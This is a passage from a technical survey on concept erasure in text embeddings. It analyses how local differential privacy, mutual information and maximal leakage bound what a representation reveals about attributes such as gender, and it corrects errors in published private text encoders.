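(ε,δ)-LIP compares each P(Z in A | c) with the overall P(Z in A) in a similar way, in both directions. (ε,δ)-PML directly requires PML(z) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but later processing of Z can break this guarantee.

For a binary concept, the smallest δ that satisfies the LDP condition with ε = 0 is the total variation distance, which is 4.0% in the Gaussian example. The smallest δ falls to 0.88% for ε = 0.1, 0.094% for ε = 0.2 and 0.0044% for ε = 0.3. The example also satisfies (ε,δ)-PML with ε = 0.2 and δ of about seven in a million. In a collection of a million biographies, an observer would be more than 61% sure of the gender of about seven people, which describes this eraser much better than "infinite" does.

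### What a small average says about δ

A small mutual information implies an LDP guarantee once failures are allowed, as measured by δ. Ngo and colleagues derive the exact trade-off, assuming that the mutual information stays below a limit for every distribution of C. They reduce Z to whether it falls in an event A, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of A under two values of C. This gives a channel with two inputs and two outputs, whose mutual information must also stay below the limit. The guaranteed δ is the largest value of p₀ − e^ε p₁ that the limit allows.

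As ε grows, this δ falls at first but then levels off, because the limit always allows an event with p₁ = 0. With a limit of 0.0069 nats, δ never drops below the 1.9% from the section on mutual information. If the limit is ln 2 or more, δ is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out.

The rule for LIP uses only the mutual information for the actual distribution of C, and its δ levels off at 1 − e^(−I) as ε grows. As stated, the rule gives a δ that can be too small. Mutual information is the average, over the values of C, of the divergence between P(Z|c) and P(Z), but the rule applies the limit I to each value separately. Suppose an eraser identifies 2% of women and outputs a blank for everyone else. With balanced groups, I(C;Z) is 0.0070 nats, so by the rule δ = 0.7% is enough for large ε. But the identifying output makes up 1% of all outputs and never occurs for men, so LIP needs a δ of at least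 1% however large ε is. Dividing I by the probability of the rarest value of C before using the formula fixes this, and gives 1.4% here.

Ngo and colleagues also convert in the opposite direction. If a channel satisfies (ε,δ(ε))-LDP for every ε, then in nats

I(C;Z) ≤ ∫ (1 + e^(−ε)) δ(ε) dε, integrated from 0 to infinity.

For the Gaussian example the integral is 0.005, about four times the true mutual information.

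Whether these versions still protect individuals depends on δ. Rare disclosure satisfies both (ε,δ)-LDP and (ε,δ)-PML with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, so choosing that value of δ means accepting such exposures. In a collection of a million biographies, δ has to be well below one in a million to make even one such exposure unlikely.

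## How does differential privacy bound mutual information?

A designer who knows nothing about how men's and women's biographies differ can still prove that an eraser satisfies local differential privacy (LDP). The previous section imposed LDP on the concept channel, which nobody can check directly. On the representation channel, the condition becomes

P(z|x) ≤ e^ε × P(z|x′) for every output z and any two inputs x and x′,

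and it involves only the eraser's own probabilities. From ε alone, one can then derive limits on mutual information, on the total variation distance (TV) between the groups and on the accuracy of every probe.

### The central and the local form

Differential privacy began with databases. In the central form, a trusted curator holds entries from many people and publishes a randomised answer Y to a question about the entries. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one entry, and the curator must ensure that any answer is at most e^ε times as likely under one database as under its neighbour. This protects each person's entry but still lets the curator publish fairly accurate averages.

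In the local form, people don't trust the curator, so they randomise their own data before handing it over. A local mechanism is mathematically a central one whose database has a single entry, so the condition applies to any two inputs, however different. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, trace the local form to Warner's 1965 randomised response, which let people answer a sensitive survey question and plausibly deny the answer afterwards.

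Concept erasure needs the local form because Z comes from one person's text. Training an eraser with a central guarantee would protect the people whose texts are in the training data, but it wouldn't limit what Z reveals about C. For example, an eraser that returns every embedding unchanged erases nothing, yet it satisfies the central form with ε = 0 because it doesn't depend on its training data.

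### From ε to nats

The simplest bound takes two lines. By the argument of the previous section, LDP implies P(z|x) ≤ e^ε P(z). Mutual information is the average of ln[P(z|x)/P(z)], and therefore

I(C;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ ε,

where the first inequality is data processing.

This is wasteful when ε is small, because the log-ratio can't be near its upper limit for every output. Let L = ln[P(z|x)/P(z|x′)] for two fixed inputs. LDP keeps L between −ε and ε. If we draw z from the distribution for x, the average of e^(−L) is exactly 1, since it is the sum of P(z|x′) over all z. The curve e^(−L) is convex, so between −ε and ε it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Averaging the line and the curve gives

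1 ≤ ½(e^ε + e^(−ε)) − ½(e^ε − e^(−ε)) × D/ε,

where D, the average of L, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions. Solving for D, we get

D ≤ ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ ε²/2.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, give an equivalent formula and note that the first inequality becomes an equality for two-valued distributions. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from P(z|x) to the overall mixture P(z) can't exceed the largest divergence between two inputs. Therefore, I(X;Z) ≤ ε²/2 as well.

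Even this bound is about four times too large. Kairouz and colleagues showed that for small ε, the mutual information is at most about ½ε² times the largest value of P(A)(1 − P(A)) over all sets A of inputs. If some set has probability ½, this limit is ε²/8, and an eraser can achieve it by reporting one noisy bit that indicates whether x is in that set.

The bound ε²/8 in fact holds for every ε and every distribution of X. Fix an output z, and let r(x) be the factor by which seeing z changes the probability of x. LDP confines ln r to an interval of length ε. Now move gradually from the beliefs before seeing z to those after it, by weighting each x in proportion to P(x) × r(x)^t and raising t from 0 to 1. The KL divergence between the final and the initial beliefs is the integral, over t, of t times the variance of ln r at that stage. A quantity confined to an interval of length ε has a variance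 of at most ε²/4, so the divergence is at most ε²/8. Averaging over z gives

I(X;Z) ≤ ε²/8.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation*, found the exact maximum when X is uniform over d values. Their optimal mechanism publishes a set of k values, and each set that contains the true value is e^ε times as likely as each set that doesn't. For small ε the best k is about half of d. As ε grows, k falls to 1, and the mechanism becomes randomised response. Their result implies that, for any d,

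I(X;Z) ≤ a − 1 − ln a, with a = ε/(1 − e^(−ε)).

The bound is 0.123 nats for ε = 1, just below ε²/8 = 0.125, and 4.9 nats for ε = 8. An eraser with ε = 1 therefore retains less than a fifth of a bit about a text in total, including gender, profession and everything else.

### How much of the concept gets through

Bounding I(X;Z) and applying data processing ignores what we know about C, for instance that it has only two values. A better route is to transfer the LDP condition itself. It holds for every pair of inputs, so it survives averaging over x with weights P(x|c) and over x′ with weights P(x′|c′):

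P(z|c) ≤ e^ε × P(z|c′).

An ε-LDP eraser thus produces an ε-LDP concept channel for every concept and every population, and nobody needs to know P(x|c).

For the accuracy of a probe, take any event A in Z, and let p and q be its probabilities under two inputs. LDP implies p ≤ e^ε q, and for the opposite event 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

p − q ≤ τ, with τ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

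So no two inputs have output distributions further apart than τ in total variation. The largest such distance over all pairs of inputs is called the eraser's Dobrushin coefficient, and it controls how much closer together the eraser moves any two groups. Let TV_X be the total variation distance between the groups' original embeddings. We can split each group's distribution into a shared part with weight 1 − TV_X and a remainder with weight TV_X. The shared parts produce identical outputs. The remainders produce outputs that differ by at most τ. Therefore

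TV in Z ≤ τ × TV_X.

Information theorists call this "contraction". The nurse-or-surgeon eraser from the first section, which swaps its label a quarter of the time, has ε = ln 3 and τ = ½. In collection A, the two genders are 0.6 apart in X and 0.3 apart in Z. In collection B, they are 0.1 apart in X and 0.05 apart in Z. The two sides of the inequality are equal in both collections.

Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for any two distributions of X, one mechanism keeps the output distributions as far apart in total variation as any ε-LDP mechanism can, at every ε. It reports which of the two distributions makes x more likely, and gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε).

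Mutual information has a matching factor. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*, credit Asoodeh and Zhang with proving that an ε-LDP mechanism shrinks every KL divergence by at least τ². Since I(C;Z) is the average divergence between a group's outputs and the overall outputs, it follows that

I(C;Z) ≤ τ² × I(C;X).

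For the nurse-or-surgeon eraser, τ² is ¼. In collection A, X contains 0.193 nats about gender, so the bound is 0.048 nats, close to the true value of 0.046. Contraction bounds were much looser when Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright introduced them in 2013. Their bound limited the divergence between outputs to min(4, e^(2ε)) × (e^ε − 1)² times the squared total variation distance between inputs. For a balanced binary concept that X fully reveals, this allows 2.95 nats at ε = 1, more than four times the most information a binary concept can contain.

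Only the factor τ in each contraction bound is certain. The other factor, TV_X or I(C;X), depends on how much the original embedding reveals about gender, and an upper bound on that is as hard to prove as the bound on Z that the designer wants. Without one, the safe assumption is that X determines C, so TV_X = 1.

### What a given ε allows

Under that assumption, the worst eraser reads C from the embedding and publishes it through randomised response. This eraser satisfies ε-LDP, so a certificate that states only ε can't exclude it. It reports the true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is therefore the highest balanced accuracy that ε allows. For a balanced binary concept, it also has the largest mutual information, by the formula of Wang and colleagues with d = 2. The last three columns give the general bounds for comparison.

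| ε | Best balanced accuracy | Largest I(C;Z) | τ² × ln 2 | ε²/8 | ε²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0012 nats | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 nats | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.60 nats | 0.64 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.69 nats | 0.69 | 8.0 | 32 |

For ε up to 1, the bound ε²/8 is within 13% of the exact value. When ε is above about 2.4, the bound exceeds ln 2, the maximum mutual information with a binary concept, so it no longer restricts that information. The contraction bound never exceeds ln 2, but at ε = 8 it is so close to ln 2 that it barely restricts the mutual information.

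Wang and colleagues say that ε ranges from 0.01 to 10 in practice. At the upper end of that range, LDP barely protects a binary attribute. With ε = 8, LDP allows an eraser to publish everyone's gender with only about one error in 3,000 cases. To guarantee that no probe exceeds a balanced accuracy of b, the designer needs ε ≤ ln[b/(1 − b)]. This limit is 0.20 for b = 55% and 0.04 for b = 51%.

By the same reasoning, with k equally likely values the best balanced accuracy is at most e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and randomised response over the k values attains this bound. For a concept with five values, such as the race categories in the clinical example, the bound at ε = 1 is 40.5%, compared with 20% for guessing.

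For small ε, bounding accuracy through mutual information gives a limit almost as tight as the exact one. For a balanced binary concept, Pinsker's inequality turns I(C;Z) ≤ ε²/8 into TV ≤ ε/2. At ε = 1, this limits accuracy to 75%, close to the exact limit of 73.1%. Starting from the weaker bound I(C;Z) ≤ ε²/2 would raise the limit to 100%, so the choice of mutual information bound matters more than the looseness of Pinsker's inequality.

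### Contraction without local differential privacy

LDP is infinite whenever some input can never produce some output, and then τ is 1 and the contraction bound is useless. Grosse and colleagues extended contraction to such cases with pointwise maximal leakage (PML). Suppose X has N possible values. An eraser satisfies (ε,c)-PML if no output has a PML about X above ε, for any distribution that gives every input a probability of at least c. Letting c approach zero recovers LDP, while c = 1/N leaves only the uniform distribution. They proved that

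TV in Z ≤ τ_c × TV_X, with τ_c = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε(1 − Nc) + 1),

or simply TV_X if τ_c exceeds 1. The proof again adds one inequality for an event to one for its opposite. The only change is that P(z|x) now has to be compared with a mixture of all inputs instead of a single x′.

One of their examples has four inputs and four outputs. Each input produces three of the outputs with probability ⅓ each and never produces the fourth, which is different for every input. By LDP, this mechanism is as bad as publishing X. But if the inputs are equally likely, no output raises the probability of any input by more than a factor of 4/3, so (ε,c)-PML holds with e^ε = 4/3 and c = ¼. This gives τ_c = ⅓, so no probe can exceed 66.7% balanced accuracy for any binary concept. The ceiling holds even if the input texts aren't uniformly distributed, because the Dobrushin coefficient depends only on the eraser. Every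 f-divergence, including KL, contracts at least as much as TV, so I(C;Z) is at most a third of I(C;X).

A designer who has the eraser's full table of probabilities can compute the Dobrushin coefficient without PML, by comparing the rows in pairs. The theorem is useful when the designer has only the privacy guarantee.

PML can also be small relative to its maximum even when two groups remain perfectly distinguishable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely types of text, and an eraser outputs 1 for type A, 0 for type B and a coin toss for every other type. No output more than doubles the probability of any type, so PML is only 0.69 out of a possible 6.9, yet a probe can always tell A from B. If the eraser later runs on a collection where all women's texts are type A and all men's are type B, its output reveals everyone's gender. Grosse and colleagues show that (ε,c)-PML can't guarantee any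 contraction once ε reaches ln[2/(Nc)], which is 0.69 for the uniform distribution.

A longer paper, *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026), extends the theorem to continuous inputs. The lower limit c then applies to the probability density, so the inputs must lie in a bounded region, and embeddings would need clipping. τ_c can equal 1 under a meaningful PML guarantee, in which case researchers can distinguish two populations with roughly as few samples as they would need without privacy. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is a concern for concept erasure, where the two populations may be men and women.

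### Bounds for whole databases

Researchers connected central differential privacy with mutual information before most of this work on local differential privacy. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) treated a query system as a channel from the true answer to the published one. It argued that ε-differential privacy implies a bound on mutual information that vanishes as ε goes to zero, and that seeing the published answer multiplies the chance of guessing the true one by at most e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε because the paper defines neighbouring databases by adding or removing one entry, so replacing an entry takes two steps.

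Their proof compares any two true answers as if they came from databases that differ in one entry, so it fails for larger databases. Suppose a curator publishes the number of women among 1,000 people with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely beforehand. The published number raises the chance of guessing the exact count from 0.1% to about 39%, a factor of nearly 400, whereas e² is only 7.4. Their formula for mutual information is also flawed because it becomes negative for outputs with high entropy, and mutual information is never negative. The main idea still holds for single entries, where the derivation of ε²/2 above applies.

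A correct bound for the whole database has to grow with the number of entries n. One can turn any database into any other by changing one entry at a time, and each change costs a factor of at most e^ε, so the database as a single input satisfies nε-LDP. Cuff and Yu obtain

I(X₁,…,Xₙ; Y) ≤ min{nε, (nε)²}.

They also cite an earlier bound of 3εn, which later authors derived from work by McGregor and colleagues (2010) on two-party protocols, in which two people who each hold private data exchange messages to compute something together. The tutorial *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes the quantity involved as the protocol's information cost, the amount that its messages leak about the participants' inputs.

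These totals can be enormous for a large database, as intended, because a useful answer must reveal something about the population. The central form guarantees only that each person's entry adds little to what the other entries already reveal. Cuff and Yu formalize this with conditional mutual information, I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ), where Xᵢ is one entry and X₋ᵢ is all the others. It measures what Y reveals about the entry to an adversary who already knows the rest of the database.

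The difference matters when entries are related. In their example, all n entries are copies of one fair coin toss, and the curator publishes the average with Laplace noise. When n is large, the noise is negligible, so anyone can infer the result of the toss and hence every entry. Yet the conditional mutual information is zero, because an adversary who knows the other entries already knows the remaining one.

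### Why a small mutual information doesn't imply differential privacy

Alvim and colleagues gave two reasons why low mutual information does not imply differential privacy. One is that mutual information weights each input by its probability, while differential privacy treats all inputs alike. Suppose an eraser outputs one of ten labels at random, except for one type of text, for which it always outputs label 1. If one text in 10,000 is of this type, the mutual information is at most 0.00023 nats. But texts of this type never produce labels 2 to 10, so the eraser is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Making the type rarer reduces the mutual information further without changing the eraser.

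A small mutual information does not imply a small ε even when it is maximized over all input distributions, which gives the channel's capacity. In their other counterexample, each input has one output that it rarely produces and is equally likely to produce any of the others. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and the rare probability set to zero, the capacity is ln(100/99), about 0.010 nats, while ε is infinite. Rare disclosure also has an infinite ε, and its capacity is 0.0069 nats.

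### An equivalence once failures are allowed

Cuff and Yu showed that the implication does hold for (ε,δ)-differential privacy, which permits a small failure probability δ. They define mutual-information differential privacy by the condition

I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) ≤ κ for every entry i and every distribution of the database

κ is the paper's ε, renamed to distinguish it from the privacy parameter. Conditioning on the other entries replaces the comparison between neighbouring databases. Because the condition takes the maximum over all distributions, it depends only on the mechanism, as differential privacy does. If the definition had fixed one distribution, the rare type of text above would have been a counterexample.

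Ordinary ε-differential privacy implies this condition with κ = min{ε, ε²}, by the convexity argument given earlier. To derive (ε,δ)-differential privacy from the condition, take two neighbouring databases and a distribution that puts probability ½ on each. The adversary then faces a balanced binary secret, so TV ≤ √(2κ), as shown in the section on mutual information. This holds for every pair of neighbours, so the mechanism satisfies (0,δ)-differential privacy with δ = √(2κ). The tightest possible δ is the TV of label flipping when its mutual information is κ.

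Setting ε to zero loses little generality. Cuff and Yu show that any (ε,δ) guarantee implies a (0,δ′) guarantee with

δ′ = 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, δ′ is 0.06. Requiring both ε and δ to go to zero is the same as requiring δ′ to go to zero.

The remaining step, from a small δ to a small mutual information, needs a limit on the number of possible values. If each entry has at most M values, or if the output has at most M + 1, they prove that

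κ ≤ 2h(δ) + 2δ ln(M + 1).

Generalising rare disclosure shows why the formula must include M. A mechanism that reveals the entry with probability δ and otherwise outputs a blank satisfies (0,δ)-differential privacy whatever the entry is, but the largest mutual information is δ ln M. With δ = 0.01, that is 0.0069 nats for a binary entry and 0.44 nats for a 64-bit number. It is infinite for an entry that can be any real number. The formula is far from tight for small M, since it gives a bound of 0.13 nats for a binary entry.

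"Equivalence" here means that making either quantity small enough forces the other below any chosen level. It doesn't imply that a bound on mutual information prevents rare disclosure, because (0,0.01)-differential privacy also allows it.

An eraser that processes one text at a time has no other entries to condition on, so the condition reduces to a limit on the eraser's capacity. Like LDP, capacity depends only on the representation channel, and it bounds I(C;Z) for every concept in every population. It can also be finite where LDP is infinite, as with the eraser in the section on maximal leakage that adds normal noise to a number between −1 and 1. The standard formula for Gaussian channels limits that eraser's capacity to ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. For a balanced binary concept, this keeps every probe's accuracy below about 89%, compared with the 84% limit from the total variation distance in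 that section.

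## Does a differentially private representation erase a concept, and at what cost?

A developer who calls a model differentially private may mean that its training satisfied central differential privacy or that its outputs satisfy local differential privacy (LDP). Only LDP limits what an output reveals about the gender of the person whose text the model has just processed.

### Private training and private outputs

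Developers usually train privately with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which caps the influence of each training record on an update and adds noise. The model still learns patterns that many records share, such as the link between certain words and gender, which appears in thousands of biographies and doesn't depend on any one of them. Private training can therefore protect every training record while the model still encodes a new applicant's gender as clearly as it would have without DP-SGD.

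*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tests this on LaBraM, a pretrained model for brain-wave recordings. The researchers used DP-SGD to train a classifier on top of it with sleep data, then measured how much an attacker could learn about a personal attribute. At ε = 4 and ε = 8, the attacker's gain was statistically indistinguishable from the gain without private training. It fell only at ε = 1, by which point the classifier's balanced accuracy at its own task had collapsed. Even that drop wasn't guaranteed, because ε here measures how well the training records are hidden.

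*RESFL* (2025) trains representations against an adversary to limit their mutual information with a sensitive attribute, and notes that this does not guarantee differential privacy for the training algorithm. The two kinds of privacy can also have opposite effects on fairness. In *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022) cite several studies in which differentially private training made models less fair to some groups. When they instead made the encoder's output private and trained the encoder against an adversary, the resulting classifiers became fairer.

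### Why a projection can't be locally private

LEACE and other deterministic erasers can't satisfy LDP on the representation channel. Suppose an eraser maps each text x to a single output g(x), and two texts x and x′ have different outputs. The output g(x) has probability 1 under x and 0 under x′, so LDP would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0,

which is false for every finite ε. Allowing a failure probability doesn't help, because δ would have to be 1. The only deterministic erasers that satisfy LDP are therefore those that give every text the same output.

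A deterministic eraser can still remove a concept completely. In the earlier example with four equally likely biographies, an eraser that maps both nurses to one output and both surgeons to another removes all information about gender. Its concept channel satisfies LDP with ε = 0, although its representation channel doesn't satisfy it for any finite ε. But proving that it removes gender requires knowing how the biographies are distributed. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* proposes a measure for this setting. It quantifies leakage about a single known secret instead of everything in the data, and it can be computed efficiently for deterministic mechanisms.

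A designer can also combine the approaches by applying LEACE first, limiting the range of the result and then adding noise. Sun and Tay (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Inference and Data Privacy in Decentralized IoT Networks*, point out that LDP is immune to pre-processing. The noise step satisfies the LDP condition for any two inputs, so it also satisfies it for any two projected embeddings. The certificate then comes from the noise, and although LEACE may well reduce the leak further, it doesn't lower the certified ε. Certifying that further reduction with the contraction bound of the previous section would require an upper bound on the total variation distance between the groups after LEACE, and nobody can measure that distance.

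### The wanted task faces the same limit

An LDP certificate applies equally to all properties of a text, including those an employer needs. Guaranteeing that no probe predicts gender with more than 55% accuracy requires ε = 0.2, which also limits accuracy on every other balanced binary property to 55%. If the 28 professions in Bias in Bios were equally common, this ε would limit accuracy at predicting profession to 4.3%, compared with 3.6% for guessing. To permit 78% accuracy, ε must be at least 4.6. At ε = 4.6, a probe could identify gender 99% of the time without violating the certificate.

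Sun and Tay call LDP a "blunt" form of protection for this reason. Their example is a wearable sensor that is allowed to report whether its owner has fallen but not whether the owner is exercising. Enough noise to hide the exercise would also hide the falls. They distinguish data privacy, which makes the raw measurements hard to recover, from inference privacy, which prevents specific conclusions. Their design uses two mechanisms in sequence, one that satisfies LDP and one that satisfies local information privacy for the private conclusion only. The second mechanism requires knowledge of how the measurements relate to that conclusion, or enough data to learn it.

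One could also accept that useful data must reveal something. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model in which utility comes from disclosing low-entropy features, which have little uncertainty. This makes sense if the secret is someone's identity and the useful information is a coarse category. It is much less helpful for concept erasure, because a concept such as gender is itself a low-entropy feature.

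### What a targeted eraser can keep

How much of this cost is avoidable? Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, answer this for a binary task Y and a binary concept C, assuming that X determines both. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups in how often Y = 1. They prove that perfect erasure allows at most

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − Δ × H(C),

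and that some eraser achieves this. Conversely, an eraser that keeps everything about Y must leak at least I(C;Y) about the concept. If task and concept are independent, there is no conflict and perfect erasure costs the task nothing.

The two collections of biographies from the first section show how this compares with LDP. The text must now reveal both gender and profession, as the theorem requires. In collection A, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. The best eraser outputs "nurse" for all male nurses and a random quarter of female nurses, "surgeon" for all female surgeons and a random quarter of male surgeons, and "unclear" for everyone else. For each gender, the output is then "nurse" 20% of the time, "surgeon" 20% and "unclear" 60%.

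| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nurses among women / men | 80% / 20% | 55% / 45% |
| Information about profession kept under perfect erasure | 0.28 of 0.69 nats | 0.62 of 0.69 nats |
| Best accuracy for profession under perfect erasure | 70% | 95% |
| Least information about gender if profession is kept in full | 0.193 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Best accuracy for profession if LDP limits gender to 55% | 55% | 55% |

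In collection B, the targeted eraser removes gender completely and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy, while LDP loses 45 points and still doesn't remove gender completely. LDP does worse here because its guarantee must hold whatever the data. If a designer tuned the targeted eraser to collection B and then used it on collection A, erasure would no longer be perfect, but the LDP limit would still hold.

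Zhao and colleagues also provide a certificate that can show an eraser is worse than necessary, though it doesn't bound what the eraser leaks. If a representation's leakage and task information place it strictly above the straight line between their two extreme solutions, a better representation must exist.

### The least-privilege theorem

Some researchers hoped for a representation that reveals the task and nothing else, for every possible secret at once. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, formalised this goal and proved a limit on it. The term "least privilege" comes from computer security, where a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

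The least-privilege principle allows for the fact that the task label Y may itself reveal other attributes. In one collection of face images, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that predicts attractiveness also reveals something about gender. This is called fundamental leakage. A representation Z satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute, seeing Z as well as Y multiplies the chance of guessing the attribute correctly by at most 2^γ, compared with seeing Y alone.

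The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and labels, and that every label has some chance of being right for every input. The second assumption is plausible if labels are subjective or contain errors. Under these assumptions, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ has at most γ bits of mutual information with Y, and predicting Y from it is at most 2^γ times as accurate as always guessing the most common label.

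The proof uses the closed form of maximal leakage. Conditioning on Y restricts the comparison to inputs that could have a given label. Every input could have any label, so this excludes no inputs, and the conditional leakage equals the ordinary maximal leakage from X to Z. That leakage is an upper bound on how much Z reveals about Y. The theorem therefore resembles the LDP argument above, with maximal leakage in place of ε.

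If the labels are a fixed function of the input, the assumption fails and the conflict can disappear, because the eraser can output only Y. Even a small amount of label noise brings the conflict back. In the example of the four biographies, suppose Z is the profession that the text describes and the recorded label Y is wrong 1% of the time. Z contains no information about gender, whether or not Y is known, yet its conditional leakage is one bit, compared with zero for perfect labels. The leakage would still be one bit if only one label in a billion were wrong.

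The attribute that leaks is a person's membership in one of 100 groups. The correctly labeled people with each label are randomly divided into 99 equal groups, and the mislabeled people form the hundredth. Someone who knows only the label can guess a person's group correctly 1% of the time. Seeing Z as well identifies the mislabeled people and raises this to 2%, a leak of one bit. The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it may be one that nobody would think of protecting, so the theorem doesn't rule out erasing a chosen concept such as gender. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the class of attributes might allow a better trade-off, though it would depart from the promise to leak nothing else.

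They also prove that ε-LDP implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε when both are measured in bits. From this they conclude that least-privilege learning can't preserve more utility than differential privacy. I think that conclusion is too strong. Their upper limit on utility is the same for both, but a designer can achieve more utility under the least-privilege principle because it is a weaker guarantee. The eraser in the last example satisfies the principle with γ = 1 and predicts the recorded label with 99% accuracy, while LDP at ε = 1 in the same units limits accuracy to 66.7%.

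Stadler and colleagues ran experiments to test whether ordinary attributes leak too. In the main one, they used about 13,000 face images with 12 attributes and trained a convolutional network to predict each attribute in turn. An attacker with a fifth of the images trained a random forest to predict another attribute from the network's last layer and the task label. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own task. When they then trained the network to hide the attribute that had leaked most, that attribute leaked less, but another leaked in its place. On census data, the attacker's gain exceeded the gain on the task for two of the four attributes tested.

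These results are stronger than the theorem in one respect, since the theorem doesn't imply that any of 12 familiar attributes must leak. But the comparison depends on how common each label is. If 90% of images share a task label, even perfect prediction improves on always guessing that label by only 0.15 bits, and the leakage about another attribute can easily exceed that.

### Erasing a concept within each task label

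He et al. build on the idea of fundamental leakage to ask what a linear eraser should remove. Global erasure equalises the mean embeddings of the two groups overall. Task-conditional erasure equalises them among people with the same task label, so the embedding adds no linear information about the concept beyond what the label provides.

When task and concept are associated, an eraser can't do both and keep a linear task signal. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean erased embeddings for the two task labels, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two groups that have label 1. If the groups have equal means within each label, their overall means differ by

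(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if the groups have the same label frequencies or the two labels have the same mean, and in the second case the linear task signal is gone.

He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to erase within each label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube. This version recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed inside a preset margin of LEACE's. A hospital that shares X-ray embeddings for this diagnosis might reasonably prefer it, but an employer who wants equal interview rates should not, because it deliberately keeps any information about gender that can be inferred from profession.

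### A private text encoder that seemed to cost nothing

In *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020), a guarantee for every concept appeared to come with almost no loss of accuracy. The user's device runs BERT on a text, rescales the resulting vector so that every entry lies between 0 and 1, and adds Laplace noise before sending it to a server. The server trains its classifier on vectors with the same level of noise. The researchers tested the method on product reviews, news articles and blog posts.

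Classifying the blog posts into ten topics was 97.1% accurate without noise and 96.7% accurate at a claimed ε of 0.05. The average accuracy of a two-layer network trained to predict the author's age group and gender fell from 66.1% to 50.3%, below the 53.0% from always guessing the more common value. On the reviews and news articles, task accuracy was slightly higher at this ε than without noise. Lyu and colleagues found no clear relationship between ε and accuracy and suggested that BERT's training makes it resistant to noise.

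But resistance to noise can't explain these figures. The most common blog topic makes up 34.2% of the test data, so under LDP at ε = 0.05, no classifier, however it is trained, can exceed an accuracy of e^0.05 times that, or 35.9%. Lyu and colleagues state their guarantee only for texts that differ in one word. But their proof relies on the range of the vector, so if the proof were correct, the guarantee would apply to any two texts.

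Maheshwari and colleagues found the error in how Lyu and colleagues set the amount of noise. The noise must be scaled to the largest possible distance between two vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Lyu and colleagues limited each entry's difference to 1 but also used 1 as the limit for the whole vector. For a vector with D entries, the correct limit is D, which is the distance between (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0). Every reported ε must therefore be multiplied by D. BERT's usual vector has 768 entries, so the claimed ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4, which guarantees almost no privacy.

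The correction doesn't account for the whole discrepancy. At the claimed ε of 0.05, the paper's noise has a scale of 20, while each entry differs by at most 1 between two texts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for two texts is then at most 0.0012 nats per entry, or 0.94 nats for 768 entries. By Pinsker's inequality, their total variation distance is at most 0.69. The topic classifier should then be wrong at least 10% of the time just at separating the most common topic from the others. Its accuracy of 96.7% suggests the noise in the experiment was weaker than the paper describes.

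Maheshwari and colleagues found the same error in a 2021 paper by Plant and co-authors. They also report that Ivan Habernal found a different error that year in ADePT, a system that rewrites texts privately. ADePT scaled its Laplace noise to the straight-line distance between vectors instead of the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. In 768 dimensions, the sum can be almost 28 times as large, and the true ε is larger by the same factor.

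LDP is attractive because anyone can check the certificate from the mechanism alone, but this helps only if someone does. Here the check was simple, since two extreme vectors refuted the claim. The failed attacks on age and gender made a false theorem look well supported. The task accuracy should have raised suspicion, because a topic classifier is also a probe. If its accuracy exceeds the limit that ε sets for every property of the text, either the proof is wrong or the experiment didn't use the mechanism described.

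### What a corrected guarantee buys

Maheshwari and colleagues then built an encoder, FEDERATE, with a valid proof of differential privacy. It rescales each vector so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, which keeps any two vectors within a distance of 2, and then adds Laplace noise. They also trained the encoder against an adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute. They tested ε from 8 to 20 and compared FEDERATE with versions that used only the adversary or only the noise. They chose the fairest model among those within one percentage point of the best validation accuracy, then trained a new two-layer classifier to predict the attribute.

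Each cell gives the accuracy for the task, then for the attribute.

| Data (task, attribute) | No protection | Adversary only | Noise only | FEDERATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
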